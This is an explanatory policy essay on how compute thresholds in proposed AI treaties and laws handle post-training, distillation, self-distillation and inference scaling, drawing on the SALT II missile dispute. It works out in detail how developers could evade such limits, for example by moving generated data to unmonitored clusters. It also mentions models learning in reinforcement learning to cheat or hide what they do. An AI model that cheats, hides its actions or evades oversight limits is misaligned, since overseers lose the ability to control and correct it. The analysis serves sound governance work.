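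California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. A fine-tuned version of such a model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the bill treated the version as a derivative and left the original developer with some responsibility for it. How responsibility is divided would matter in a treaty too, because the company that published the parameters and the person who retrained them may be in different countries.

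The table shows how much post-training each clause would allow on the imaginary model before its ban or extra duties applied.

| Clause | Post-training allowed | Share of original compute | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI fixed ceiling | 10²³ FLOP | 0.1% | $126,000 |
| EU ratio | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 33% | $42 million |
| SB 1047 fixed amount | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 30% | $38 million |
| Running total, ban at 10²⁴ | None | 0% | $0 |
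| Running total, ban at 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 900% | $1.1 billion |

The EU and Californian figures are so much higher partly because they are meant to determine which company has to document and test a model. A ratio is a sensible way to judge whose work a model mostly is, but a bad way to judge danger. The more computation went into the original model, the more a ratio lets others add, so it allows the most additional training on the strongest models. A fixed ceiling allows fewer training tokens for larger models. The limit is 56 billion tokens for the imaginary model but 2.4 trillion for one with 7 billion parameters, which is unlikely to become dangerous however long someone trains it.

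R1 shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its 2 × 10²³ FLOP would have been twice the MIRI ceiling. Under the EU's rule, modifying a model of V3's size produces a new model only at about 10²⁴ FLOP, five times what R1 used. The EU would therefore have regarded R1, one of the most influential reasoning models of 2025, as a modified V3.

For a ban, the fixed ceiling looks like the best of the four. It also needs only one measurement, whereas a ratio requires knowing the original training compute as well, which many developers keep secret. But the ceiling depends on post-training staying fairly inefficient. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an innovation that used fine-tuning compute much more efficiently would pose a major risk to their agreement and might come with little warning.

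### The SS-25 and the 5% rule

Arms control negotiators faced almost the same drafting problem in the 1970s. They wanted to stop each side from developing new missiles, but neither side would give up the right to maintain and improve its existing ones.

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. The Carter administration had first proposed banning all new types of intercontinental missile, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). The Soviets refused, and the two sides agreed in Article IV of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* that each could test and deploy one new type of light intercontinental missile. The article counts a missile as new if it had not been flight-tested by 1 May 1979. Article X permits "modernization and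 replacement" within the treaty's other limits.

The negotiators therefore had to decide when a modernized missile became a new one. They agreed that a change of up to 5% in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight was a modification, and a bigger change made a new type. Throw-weight is roughly the weight of the payload a missile can deliver, including its warheads. A modernized missile also had to keep the same number of stages and type of fuel, according to *SALT Shakers*, an article from the period.

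In 1982 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that Americans called the SS-24, and declared it as its one new type. In early 1983 it began testing another, the SS-25, which it described as a modernized version of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The US government said the SS-25's throw-weight was 50% greater than the SS-13's, ten times the permitted change. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of staff, replied that the Americans had underestimated the old missile and overestimated the new one.

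Akhromeyev's claim required large American errors. For the real difference to be within 5%, the United States would have had to get both throw-weights wrong by 15% to 20%, in opposite directions. Outsiders couldn't rule this out, because the Soviets did not disclose their missiles' specifications. American analysts had to infer them by watching test flights and intercepting telemetry, the data a missile radios to the ground during a test.

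Even without a dispute, a 5% rule required more precision than the analysts had. US uncertainty about the volume of existing Soviet missiles was around 10%, according to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, an article in the CIA's online archive. With an error that size, a replacement exactly as big as the old missile could look like a new type. The article also reports that the Soviets first tested an earlier missile, the SS-19, in early 1973, and that it took US intelligence until early 1975 to estimate its size and throw-weight confidently enough to question them about it.

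The Soviets also encrypted much of their telemetry, and US officials said the encryption was most extensive on the SS-25. SALT II prohibited encryption only where it impeded verification, and American negotiators conceded that deciding when it did was a "judgment call". *SALT Shakers* explains that both powers wanted to keep the right to encrypt, and that a more specific rule would have required the United States to reveal what its intelligence services could intercept.

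American opinion was divided. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reported that US intelligence saw too many improvements for the missile to count as a modernization, but that the definition was imprecise and some analysts thought the missile might be allowed by a loophole. The two governments could discuss ambiguous situations and volunteer information in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they had set up in 1972, but nothing in the treaty text gave the commission power to impose a ruling.

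In October 1985 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger confirmed that the Soviets were deploying the SS-25 missile and called it an "unquestionable violation" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*). A Soviet Foreign Ministry spokesman denied any breach of the SALT II treaty the next day (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*). That December, President Reagan reported a "pattern of Soviet noncompliance", and *National Security Decision Directive 260* repeated the finding. By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s, and Reagan had announced that the United States would exceed the treaty's limits, citing Soviet noncompliance. The treaty was also fragile because the US Senate had never ratified it.

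One lesson of the dispute is that parties to a rule on modified models should record the baseline when the agreement starts. This is easier with open-weight models than with missiles, because everyone can keep an identical copy of the original. But nobody can tell from the copy how much computation produced it, and a ratio clause depends on that figure. Suppose outside estimates for the imaginary model range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A third of the original is then between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a modification of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP creates a new model under the low estimate but not under the high one. Estimates this imprecise are realistic. Anthropic said in December 2026 that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind its models.

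The margin in the rule should also be wider than the error in the measurement. An inspector who knows how many chip-hours a run took but not its utilization, which might be between 20% and 60%, can be wrong by a factor of three. Under a ceiling of 10²³ FLOP, a developer who keeps good logs could safely use 9 × 10²² FLOP, but one who relies on the inspector's estimate should probably stay below 3 × 10²².

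The 5% rule also missed one of the SS-25's most important improvements, its mobility, which was not on the list of dimensions. The Soviets carried the missile on a truck, which made it much harder to destroy than a missile in a fixed silo. A protocol to SALT II had prohibited mobile launchers, but only until the end of 1981. Measuring changes to a model by the computation they used has the same limitation, because it can miss important improvements. A short RL run that teaches a model to work unsupervised for days could matter more than a long one that improves its French.

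### Safety fixes, specialised models and exemptions

A low limit on post-training could block work that almost everyone wants, such as training a model to stop helping people make weapons or to read medical records well for a hospital.

Most such projects need less compute than the objection suggests. Suppose a developer trains the imaginary model to refuse dangerous requests, with three passes through 100,000 example conversations of 1,000 tokens each. This takes 5.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which the developer wouldn't have to report under the MIRI draft. Training the model on 50 billion tokens of medical text takes 9 × 10²² FLOP, which the draft allows with approval. Doubling the text to 100 billion tokens would exceed the ceiling, but the hospital could train a model a tenth of the size on the same text for 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, and a smaller model would be good enough for many specialised uses.

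The objection is stronger for problems that arise during RL. If a model learned from flawed environments to cheat or to hide what it was doing, the developer may have to fix the environments and repeat much of the RL. For a frontier model, that could easily take more than 10²³ FLOP. Under a strict ceiling, the developer would have to either run a model with a known fault or withdraw it.

Scher and colleagues propose listing approved techniques and exempting activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology. Developers who need approval for a run must submit all their code and data. They can ask in advance for permission to make small changes during the run. The Coalition Technical Body can request copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's abilities look worrying.

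The list of approved techniques addresses a different problem from the exemptions. It can stop a developer from using a new and more efficient RL method, but it can't be used to separate safe projects from dangerous ones, because the same approved method can train a model to refuse an attack or to carry one out. A single run can also serve several purposes. Kaplan notes that the RL stage that teaches a model to write code also teaches it to be honest and harmless. If a developer declares a run as safety training and the model comes out better at programming, inspectors would have trouble showing that the developer intended this.

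Every exemption therefore depends on a judgment about purpose instead of a numerical limit. Without further limits, a developer could use 10²⁵ FLOP of RL to train a general model, mostly on biology problems, and describe the project as medical technology. SALT II had the same weakness, since the Soviets defended the SS-25 as the kind of modernization the treaty allowed. Drafters can reduce the risk by giving each exemption its own compute ceiling, an expiry date, and a named base model and dataset. They can also require the same capability tests before and after training, with a pause if general abilities rise by more than an agreed amount.

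## Distillation and training on another model's output

In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the output of another (the teacher), as s1 did on a Google model's worked solutions. A limit on training computation applies to what the student's developer used, which can be a tiny part of the computation needed to produce the student's abilities.

### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 100,000 of them, and the software around it then picks one. Suppose a teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with a 90% probability for Canberra, 6% for Sydney, 1% for Melbourne and almost nothing for any other word. In ordinary pre-training, a student would learn only from the word that happened to come next in the text. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities learns from the whole list.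 The training software adjusts the student to reduce

−Σ (teacher's probability) × log(student's probability),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The student therefore learns that Canberra is right, and also that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

Anyone who runs an open-weight teacher can get its full probabilities for each next token. Companies that sell access to a closed model usually return only text, so the student trains on the teacher's answers as if they were ordinary documents. This method is cruder but has the same effect on average. If the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% probability when asked for Australia's capital, about nine in ten of its answers will say Canberra, and a student trained on enough of them will learn similar probabilities. Distillation therefore takes more text when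 the probabilities are hidden, but it is still possible.

Distillation helps most with abilities that take a lot of compute to discover through reinforcement learning. Once a teacher model has found a good line of reasoning, a student model can copy it and get feedback on every token, not just on the final answer.

In 2025, DeepSeek compared RL with distillation on an open base model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems from the 2024 mathematics competition after RL alone, and 73% when it was instead fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, not far below R1's 80%. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, one pass through them took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold.

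A student model can copy only what the teacher model's answers contain, and a small student can't hold everything a large teacher knows. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training examples didn't cover. Distillation seems to work best for a well-defined skill and a base model that already has most of the relevant knowledge. These limits are only slightly reassuring, because some dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks, are also fairly well defined.

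### What the student's training cost leaves out

Suppose a developer trains a 32-billion-parameter student on 50 billion tokens written by a teacher with 200 billion active parameters. Training the student takes

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP,

just under the 10²² reporting threshold in the MIRI draft. Writing the tokens takes

2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰) = 2 × 10²² FLOP.

Fifty billion tokens are far too few to teach a model of this size language from scratch, so the student would start as an open-weight model that someone else had pre-trained, perhaps on 18 trillion tokens. The table gives the total cost of producing the student's abilities, assuming the same rental price and utilization as before.

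| Computation | FLOP | Chip rental | Counted under the MIRI draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 10²⁶ | $126 million | No |
| Pre-training the student's base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | $4.4 million | No |
| Writing the 50 billion tokens | 2 × 10²² | $25,000 | No |
| Training the student on them | 9.6 × 10²¹ | $12,000 | Yes |

Only the last row counts, because the draft defines a training run as computation that optimizes parameters. The developer wouldn't have to tell anyone about the project. If the draft also counted the writing, the total would be about 3 × 10²² FLOP, and the developer would need approval. Neither count includes the teacher's training, which took about ten thousand times as much computation as the student's.

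The project wouldn't need a monitored facility either. Sixteen H100s could generate the tokens and train the student model in about eight weeks at 40% utilization. In practice it would take somewhat longer, since chips usually run less efficiently when generating text.

Strong teacher models would also remain available, because the draft lets people keep using existing models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes the 10²⁴ FLOP limit as a gamble that this much computation isn't enough to train a superintelligence with pre-agreement algorithms and data quality. Distillation weakens the assumption about data, because a strong model's answers can be much better training material than the text they replace.

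The draft has no clause on distillation, but some of its other rules would affect it. Inspectors could look for a teacher's output in the training data that developers must submit for runs above 10²² FLOP, and the list of approved techniques could exclude distillation from those runs. In Article VIII, Scher and colleagues also restrict research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade the computational thresholds". The first two rules would not apply to the student in the example, because its training run stays under 10²² FLOP. The third probably wouldn't either, because its developer could use a method that has been public for years.

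### The accusations of 2026

Some developers may already be distilling other companies' models on a large scale. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Earlier that month, OpenAI had made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee. None of the three companies had responded publicly when the trade site TechInformed reported Anthropic's allegations.

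Both accusers compete with the companies they accused, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much anyone gained from them, but it does show that the worked example is realistic. At an average of about 3,100 tokens each, 16 million answers from Claude would total 50 billion tokens. Even DeepSeek's share, the smallest, was 150 times the number of examples used to train s1.

Lifland and colleagues give a rough independent estimate of the gain. They put the American lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, and think much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in the United States. They estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese developers would then progress at between a third and two-thirds of their current speed. The estimate is a judgment, and it doesn't separate distillation from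 borrowed algorithms, so distillation alone presumably accounts for less than the full difference.

The estimate also implies that if the sanctioned regime keeps improving its models and sells access to them, developers outside it can improve theirs too. Lifland and colleagues count this in favour of slowing American companies, because Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distill.

The companies objected to distillation without permission. Anthropic says distillation is legitimate and that leading laboratories routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objected to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. Fortune (2026) also raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Permission is irrelevant to a ban on dangerous models, because a student model is equally dangerous whether its developer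 paid for the teacher's output, took it under a false name or owned the teacher.

### Drafting options

*Counting data generation.* The smallest change to the MIRI draft would be to say that computation used to write, filter or grade training data counts toward the run that uses the data, no matter who performed it. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the count by buying the tokens from another company. As with RL, discarded answers should count too. If the teacher in the example answered every question four times and the developer kept only the best answer, writing the answers would take 8 × 10²² FLOP.

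Someone who buys tokens often can't find out how many active parameters the teacher has, so the clause would need a default count. If the parties assumed 400 billion, each token would count as 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP, and 50 billion tokens as 4 × 10²² FLOP. A buyer who proved that the teacher was smaller could ask for a lower figure.

The compute needed to generate a token is a poor guide to the token's value, though, and it is falling. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) finds that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the most efficient size for their training budgets. Smaller models use less compute per token, so a fixed compute limit would allow more tokens each year.

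*Multiplying the student's computation.* *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) recommends that regulators allow for developers needing up to about ten times less computation when they reuse an existing model in this way. With a multiplier of ten, the student in the example would count as 9.6 × 10²² FLOP. It would need approval but would fall just below the 10²³ FLOP threshold at which post-training is banned.

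Inspectors could apply this rule knowing only that a teacher model was used. But the rule would treat a student of an obsolete model the same as a student of a frontier model. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledge that current estimates of such savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

California's vetoed SB 1047 had a category for derivatives of the models it covered. As Pistillo and Villalobos quote the bill, every kind of derivative was a copy of the original model, whether unmodified, modified or combined with other software. The category therefore excluded a separate model trained on the original's outputs, since that model was not a copy.

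New York's legislature addressed this in the RAISE Act, a frontier AI safety bill it passed in June 2025. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also included any model that a developer produced by distilling a model of that kind, if the new model's compute cost more than $5 million. At the rental price used here, $5 million buys about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 400 times as much as the student in the example used. The clause covered only students of models that met the first definition, so it would not have covered a student's own student.

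Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to amend it along the lines of California's SB 53. SB 53 has no distillation clause, so the amendment probably removed New York's. Anyone citing that clause as a precedent should check the amended text first.

Under a ban, this kind of rule would be drastic. Prohibiting every student of a model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would include a hospital's small model that had learned to sort letters from a few thousand AI-written examples. The web now contains so much AI-written text that almost any new language model is a student to some degree. The parties could set a minimum amount of teacher text, but any minimum high enough to exempt the hospital's model would also exempt s1, which improved greatly with only 1,000 examples.

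*Limiting access to the teacher.* Companies in the sanctioned regime could sell large amounts of output only to licensed customers. Scher and colleagues mention the possibility of barring countries outside the agreement from using models over the internet. A cap on each account wouldn't be enough. Anthropic's figures of 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Companies would have to check customers' identities and apply the limit to each customer. The limit wouldn't affect open-weight teachers, which anyone can run privately.

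*Banning training on the output.* Lifland and colleagues propose that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from their own customers. Otherwise, a company could meet their proposed minimum for serving customers by having a "customer" generate training data and send it back. They would rely on auditors with extensive access inside the companies, and think whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh. They also warn that companies could stockpile generated data in advance. A treaty would therefore need to cover stockpiles that existed before it took effect.

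Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's output looks like the best starting point for a prohibition, with a default for unknown teachers and a licence for bulk access to closed ones. It extends a measurement the parties already need, and it makes developers of large student models ask permission without banning every model trained on another's output. It wouldn't stop a project as small as s1. The only real protection against projects that small is not to publish teachers and base models good enough to make them dangerous.

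### When a model becomes its own teacher

A developer can use distillation without having access to someone else's stronger model. It can let its own model work longer on each problem, which is called inference scaling, then train the model to produce the same results quickly. The improved model can then work longer again and do better still. This method is called iterated distillation and amplification.

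DeepMind used it in 2017 to train AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Ord describes how it worked. The program's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. The network started with random parameters, and its training repeated two steps:

1. *Amplification.* Two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program called the network thousands of times to explore possible continuations. This made the play much stronger than the network's first guesses, and much more expensive.
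2. *Distillation.* Further training brought the network's first guesses closer to the moves that the search had favoured, and its estimates closer to the actual results of the games.

After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Within 72 hours it could beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games, or about 1,160 rounds by Ord's calculation. By then the network had learned nearly all it could from its own searches, according to *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's analysis.

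With search, the final program had an Elo rating (the standard measure of playing strength) of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the network was rated 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. It had started with random guesses and reached that level through training that used no human games and no stronger teacher.

Ord suggests that developers might do the same with language models. They would let a model such as GPT-4o reason at length, as o1 does, then train a new model to give answers of the same quality without the long reasoning, and repeat. Each round might take much less time than the gap between major pre-training runs.

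A ban on large training runs could miss most of this work. Suppose a developer starts with a 32-billion-parameter open model and 5 million problems with checkable answers. In each round, the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning per problem, which takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The developer then trains it on short solutions of 500 tokens each, which takes 4.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training accounts for 13% of the round's compute and is less than a twentieth of the MIRI reporting threshold. After 20 rounds, the training adds up to 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, still under the threshold even if the parties treat all the rounds as one run. Sixteen H100s could complete all 20 rounds, including the generation, in about four and a half months.

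The rest of the work is inference, which the MIRI draft allows on existing models. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables so that they can run models but not train large ones. A facility with these connections could still do 87% of the work in each round. The short solutions from one round would take up about 10 gigabytes, which the developer could carry on a memory stick to a small unmonitored cluster.

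If the parties also counted the inference, the 20 rounds would total about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. The developer would need approval, and inspectors could test the model between rounds and order a pause if it was improving too fast. Ord notes that the EU's AI Act, which counts such inference, requires oversight only when a company puts the model on the EU market. Until then, a company could greatly improve its internal models without outsiders knowing. Ord therefore favours requiring companies to disclose what their current systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near term.

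Nobody knows whether the method would take language models very far. Ord lists several ways it could fail: the gains might level off quickly, each round might need a larger model or take too long, or the engineering might take years. It might also work only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Go suits the method unusually well because the rules determine who won every game. No such rules determine which essay is better, so errors in judging one round's essays could carry over into the next. In October 2025, Ord added that there was no sign that laboratories had made the method work for language models, and that this should lower expectations.

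In August 2026, during a fellowship with MIRI's technical governance team, Ruiloba Portilla looked for signs of the method in public data. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance had been falling by a median factor of about 73 a year, though other ways of averaging the same data gave factors from 27 to 32,000. Together with the trend toward smaller models, this makes large amounts of high-quality reasoning cheap to produce. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the preconditions for the method are in place, but that the data can't show whether any laboratory is using it.

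That evidence is weak, because companies would also want small, cheap models to serve their customers. But public data would look much the same if a laboratory had made the method work. Inspectors could tell only by checking what a developer does with the text its models generate, so an agreement that permits inference should at least require developers to keep records of any model output they use for training.

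## Extra computation when a model is used

Inference scaling doesn't change a model's parameters, so a limit on training computation doesn't apply to it. Ord argues that enough extra inference could make a model trained below a threshold as capable as one trained above it. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could use 10,000 times more inference than usual and perform like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow the smaller training run with approval but ban the larger one.

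### Why a few tasks are cheap and millions are not

A model can use extra inference to reason for longer, as o1 does, or to make many separate attempts. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. But extra attempts are only useful if the right answer can be identified, so they help much more with writing a program, which software can test, than with writing a business plan. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

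Suppose a model with 20 billion parameters was trained on 8.3 trillion tokens, which takes 10²⁴ FLOP. It usually uses 10,000 tokens per task. With 10,000 times more inference, it uses 100 million tokens, at 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP each, or 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. At the rental price and utilization used earlier, that costs about $5. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP costs about $1.3 billion, so the extra inference costs more than that training run only after about 250 million tasks.

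Extra inference is more practical for a few important tasks than for serving millions of customers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Ord gives the example of an AI that might have cost $1 an hour to run if more pre-training had improved it, but costs $10,000 an hour because the improvement comes from inference. At that price it wouldn't replace many workers, but someone who wants help with one weapon doesn't need it to be cheap. Ord suggests they might use 100,000 times the normal inference.

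Ord also cautions that performance often reaches a plateau that no amount of extra computation can overcome without new research. Companies are working on this, and OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times more computation than the company's smallest reasoning model, o1-mini. Models with a lot of training also benefit from extra inference, so Ord expects the most capable systems to continue using large amounts of training computation. He would therefore keep compute thresholds.

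### How much training can inference replace?

*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) is the usual source for estimates of how much extra inference would make up for less training. It covers five techniques, including repeated attempts and a search through possible moves in a board game.

| Kind of task | Extra inference | Training computation saved |
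|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with answers that are cheap to check | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Ord's example cuts training compute by a factor of 1,000. Under these estimates, that is possible only for tasks whose answers are easy to check, and only with at least 100,000 times more inference compute. The example is therefore somewhat optimistic about what inference can achieve. The last row is also the least certain, because it extrapolates results from programming and formal mathematics over twice the range of the data. The paper names hacking and chip design as important tasks that might belong in that row.

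These estimates predate reasoning models such as o1. In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla tested the argument on newer data, combining test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, with estimates of the models' training computation. The four tests covered science questions, competition mathematics, expert questions from many fields, and reasoning about long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into eight bands by the number of tokens used, averaged the ten best scores in each band, and repeated this for models with different amounts of training and from different half-years.

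The results support Ord's reservations more than Ord's example. In every release period, each additional token helped less than the one before, and every model's scores eventually stopped rising. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens and could usually use more tokens before they reached a plateau. Models with more training computation also scored higher at any given token budget.

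Ruiloba Portilla estimates that offsetting a tenfold cut in training computation takes about 25 times as much inference computation, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. The token counts quoted for this comparison give a lower figure of 14.4 times, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. To score 70% on the science questions, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, and models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Both figures fall within the 2023 range for most language tasks, but a drafter should calculate with both.

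Even 1.2 may overstate the extra computation needed at inference, because each token from a larger model takes more computation. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in training computation evenly between parameters and data, the model becomes about 3.2 times larger, and the computation per token rises by the same factor. To match it, the smaller model would need 14.4 times as many tokens but only about 4.6 times as much computation. Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that counting tokens is imprecise for this reason.

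The exchange rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released the open-weight models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same day, and used about nine times more computation to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that the larger model scored higher on every test at every token budget. It also gained about five times as much as the smaller model from additional tokens on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, though the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. In general, the larger model benefited more on harder tests, which suggests that additional tokens alone don't enable a small model to do the hardest tasks. But each of these rates comes from only two settings per model, low and high reasoning effort.

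The wider data are also limited because there are few results for any one combination of training computation, token budget and release date, most of the tests have checkable answers, and companies rarely disclose their training computation. The curves join results from different models, so they don't show how much any one model could improve with more tokens. Most importantly for a ban, the analysis leaves out repeated attempts, the most powerful method in the 2023 estimates.

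*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, covers some of what is missing. It gave 12 models up to 100 million tokens per attempt and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain on five of the study's seven tests from raising the token budget above the level evaluators normally use.

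| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

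HealthBench shows the clearest plateau, since 625 times more tokens produced almost no gain. The SWE-Bench Pro result is less informative because its budget less than doubled. The two largest gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems.

The other two tests involved hacking. On 71 short hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each attempt had worked. This is fairly realistic for hacking, because an attacker can usually tell whether an attack got in, but it could make other kinds of test unrealistic.

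At large budgets, newer models usually solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that a plateau can result from the test itself, such as from a limit on time or steps. This could explain some of the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data. But the study doesn't compare models by training computation, so it can't replace the exchange rate.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a case in which a better way of combining attempts let a 4-billion-parameter model match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also discuss the objection that the underlying model still limits what extra inference can do, and answer that more people can reach a dangerous level of ability even if the most capable systems stay the same. A treaty has to address both wider access to dangerous abilities and improvements in the most capable systems.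 For wider access, the limit on extra inference is reassuring only if it keeps models below the dangerous level.

Extra inference may also require a smaller increase in computation than reinforcement learning (RL) for the same improvement. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates that matching the gain from 100 times more inference takes 10,000 times more RL computation. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the estimate rests on a few points read from charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. If Ord is even roughly right, a developer who reaches a limit on post-training would have a good reason to use more inference.

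### Lowering the training limit

The simplest response is to assume that people will use extra inference and set the training limit lower to compensate. If they use 10ᵃ times more tokens than usual, and saving one order of magnitude of training costs *r* orders of magnitude of tokens, then

training limit = highest acceptable level ÷ 10^(a/r).

Suppose the parties want no system to outperform a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP and run with a normal token budget. The table gives the limit for the two estimates from Ruiloba Portilla's data and for both ends of the 2023 range for most language tasks. It uses tokens as a measure of inference.

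| Extra tokens per task | r = 2 | r = 1.4 | r = 1.2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 100 times | 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 times | 10²⁴ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 10²² |

The choice between 1.4 and 1.2 changes the limit by a factor of 1.7 at 100 times more tokens and by a factor of three at 10,000 times. The amount of extra inference the parties expect matters far more. The middle row seems reasonable for most tasks. The bottom row assumes that performance keeps rising as inference grows by four orders of magnitude, which the evidence supports only where answers are easy to check. The parties might still have to use the bottom row if their treaty is mainly about hacking.

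The same calculation shows how much of the MIRI draft's safety margin extra inference could use up. With 100 times more tokens, a model at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would perform like one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁵ to 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This estimate is rough because the exchange rate comes from one score on one test. But the effect is large enough that the parties shouldn't also count the whole margin as protection against better training methods.

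Ord suggests two thresholds: 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training for models in general, and perhaps 10²⁴ for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference. Ord concedes that this would make the rule less clear-cut. Leading models now routinely reason at length, so the lower threshold would be the relevant one in practice, and the parties might as well apply it to all models.

A lower limit needs no new inspections, which is a big advantage. But it also stops harmless projects whose users would never run 100 times more computation on a task, and it doesn't affect models that already exist.

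### Limits on inference itself

The parties could also cap how fast anyone may run a model. *Keep the Future Human* gives 10²⁰ FLOP per second as an example, the same figure as its hardware ban. At 40% utilization, a system at that cap could use the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model to finish two 100-million-token tasks every second. The cap would limit how many copies of an AI could work at once, which matters if the fear is a huge automated workforce, but it would barely affect someone with one dangerous task.

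A much lower cap has the same weakness. Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities, could complete the $5 task in about 11 minutes and repeat it roughly 137 times a day. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so the real number would be lower, but even ten a day could be enough for an attacker. Ord points out that inference is also easier than training to spread across several sites.

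Requiring approval for very large single-task computation budgets targets the problem more directly. *Keep the Future Human* describes metered inference, in which a user gets permission for a set amount of computation and has to ask again when it runs out. According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), companies that sell access to models already count the tokens in each request, including the reasoning that customers don't see.

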